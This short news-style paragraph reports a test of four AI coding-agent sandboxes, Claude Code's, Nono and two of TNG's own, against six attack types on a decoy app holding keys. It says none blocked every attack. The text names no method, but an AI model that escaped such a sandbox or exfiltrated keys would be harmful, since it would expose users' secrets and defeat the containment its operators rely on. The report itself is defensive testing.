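In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack. The sandboxes were Claude Code's, Nono and two that TNG had developed. The test project was a fake app with a file full of keys. No sandbox blocked every attack, but TNG concluded that any of them was better than running an agent without one.
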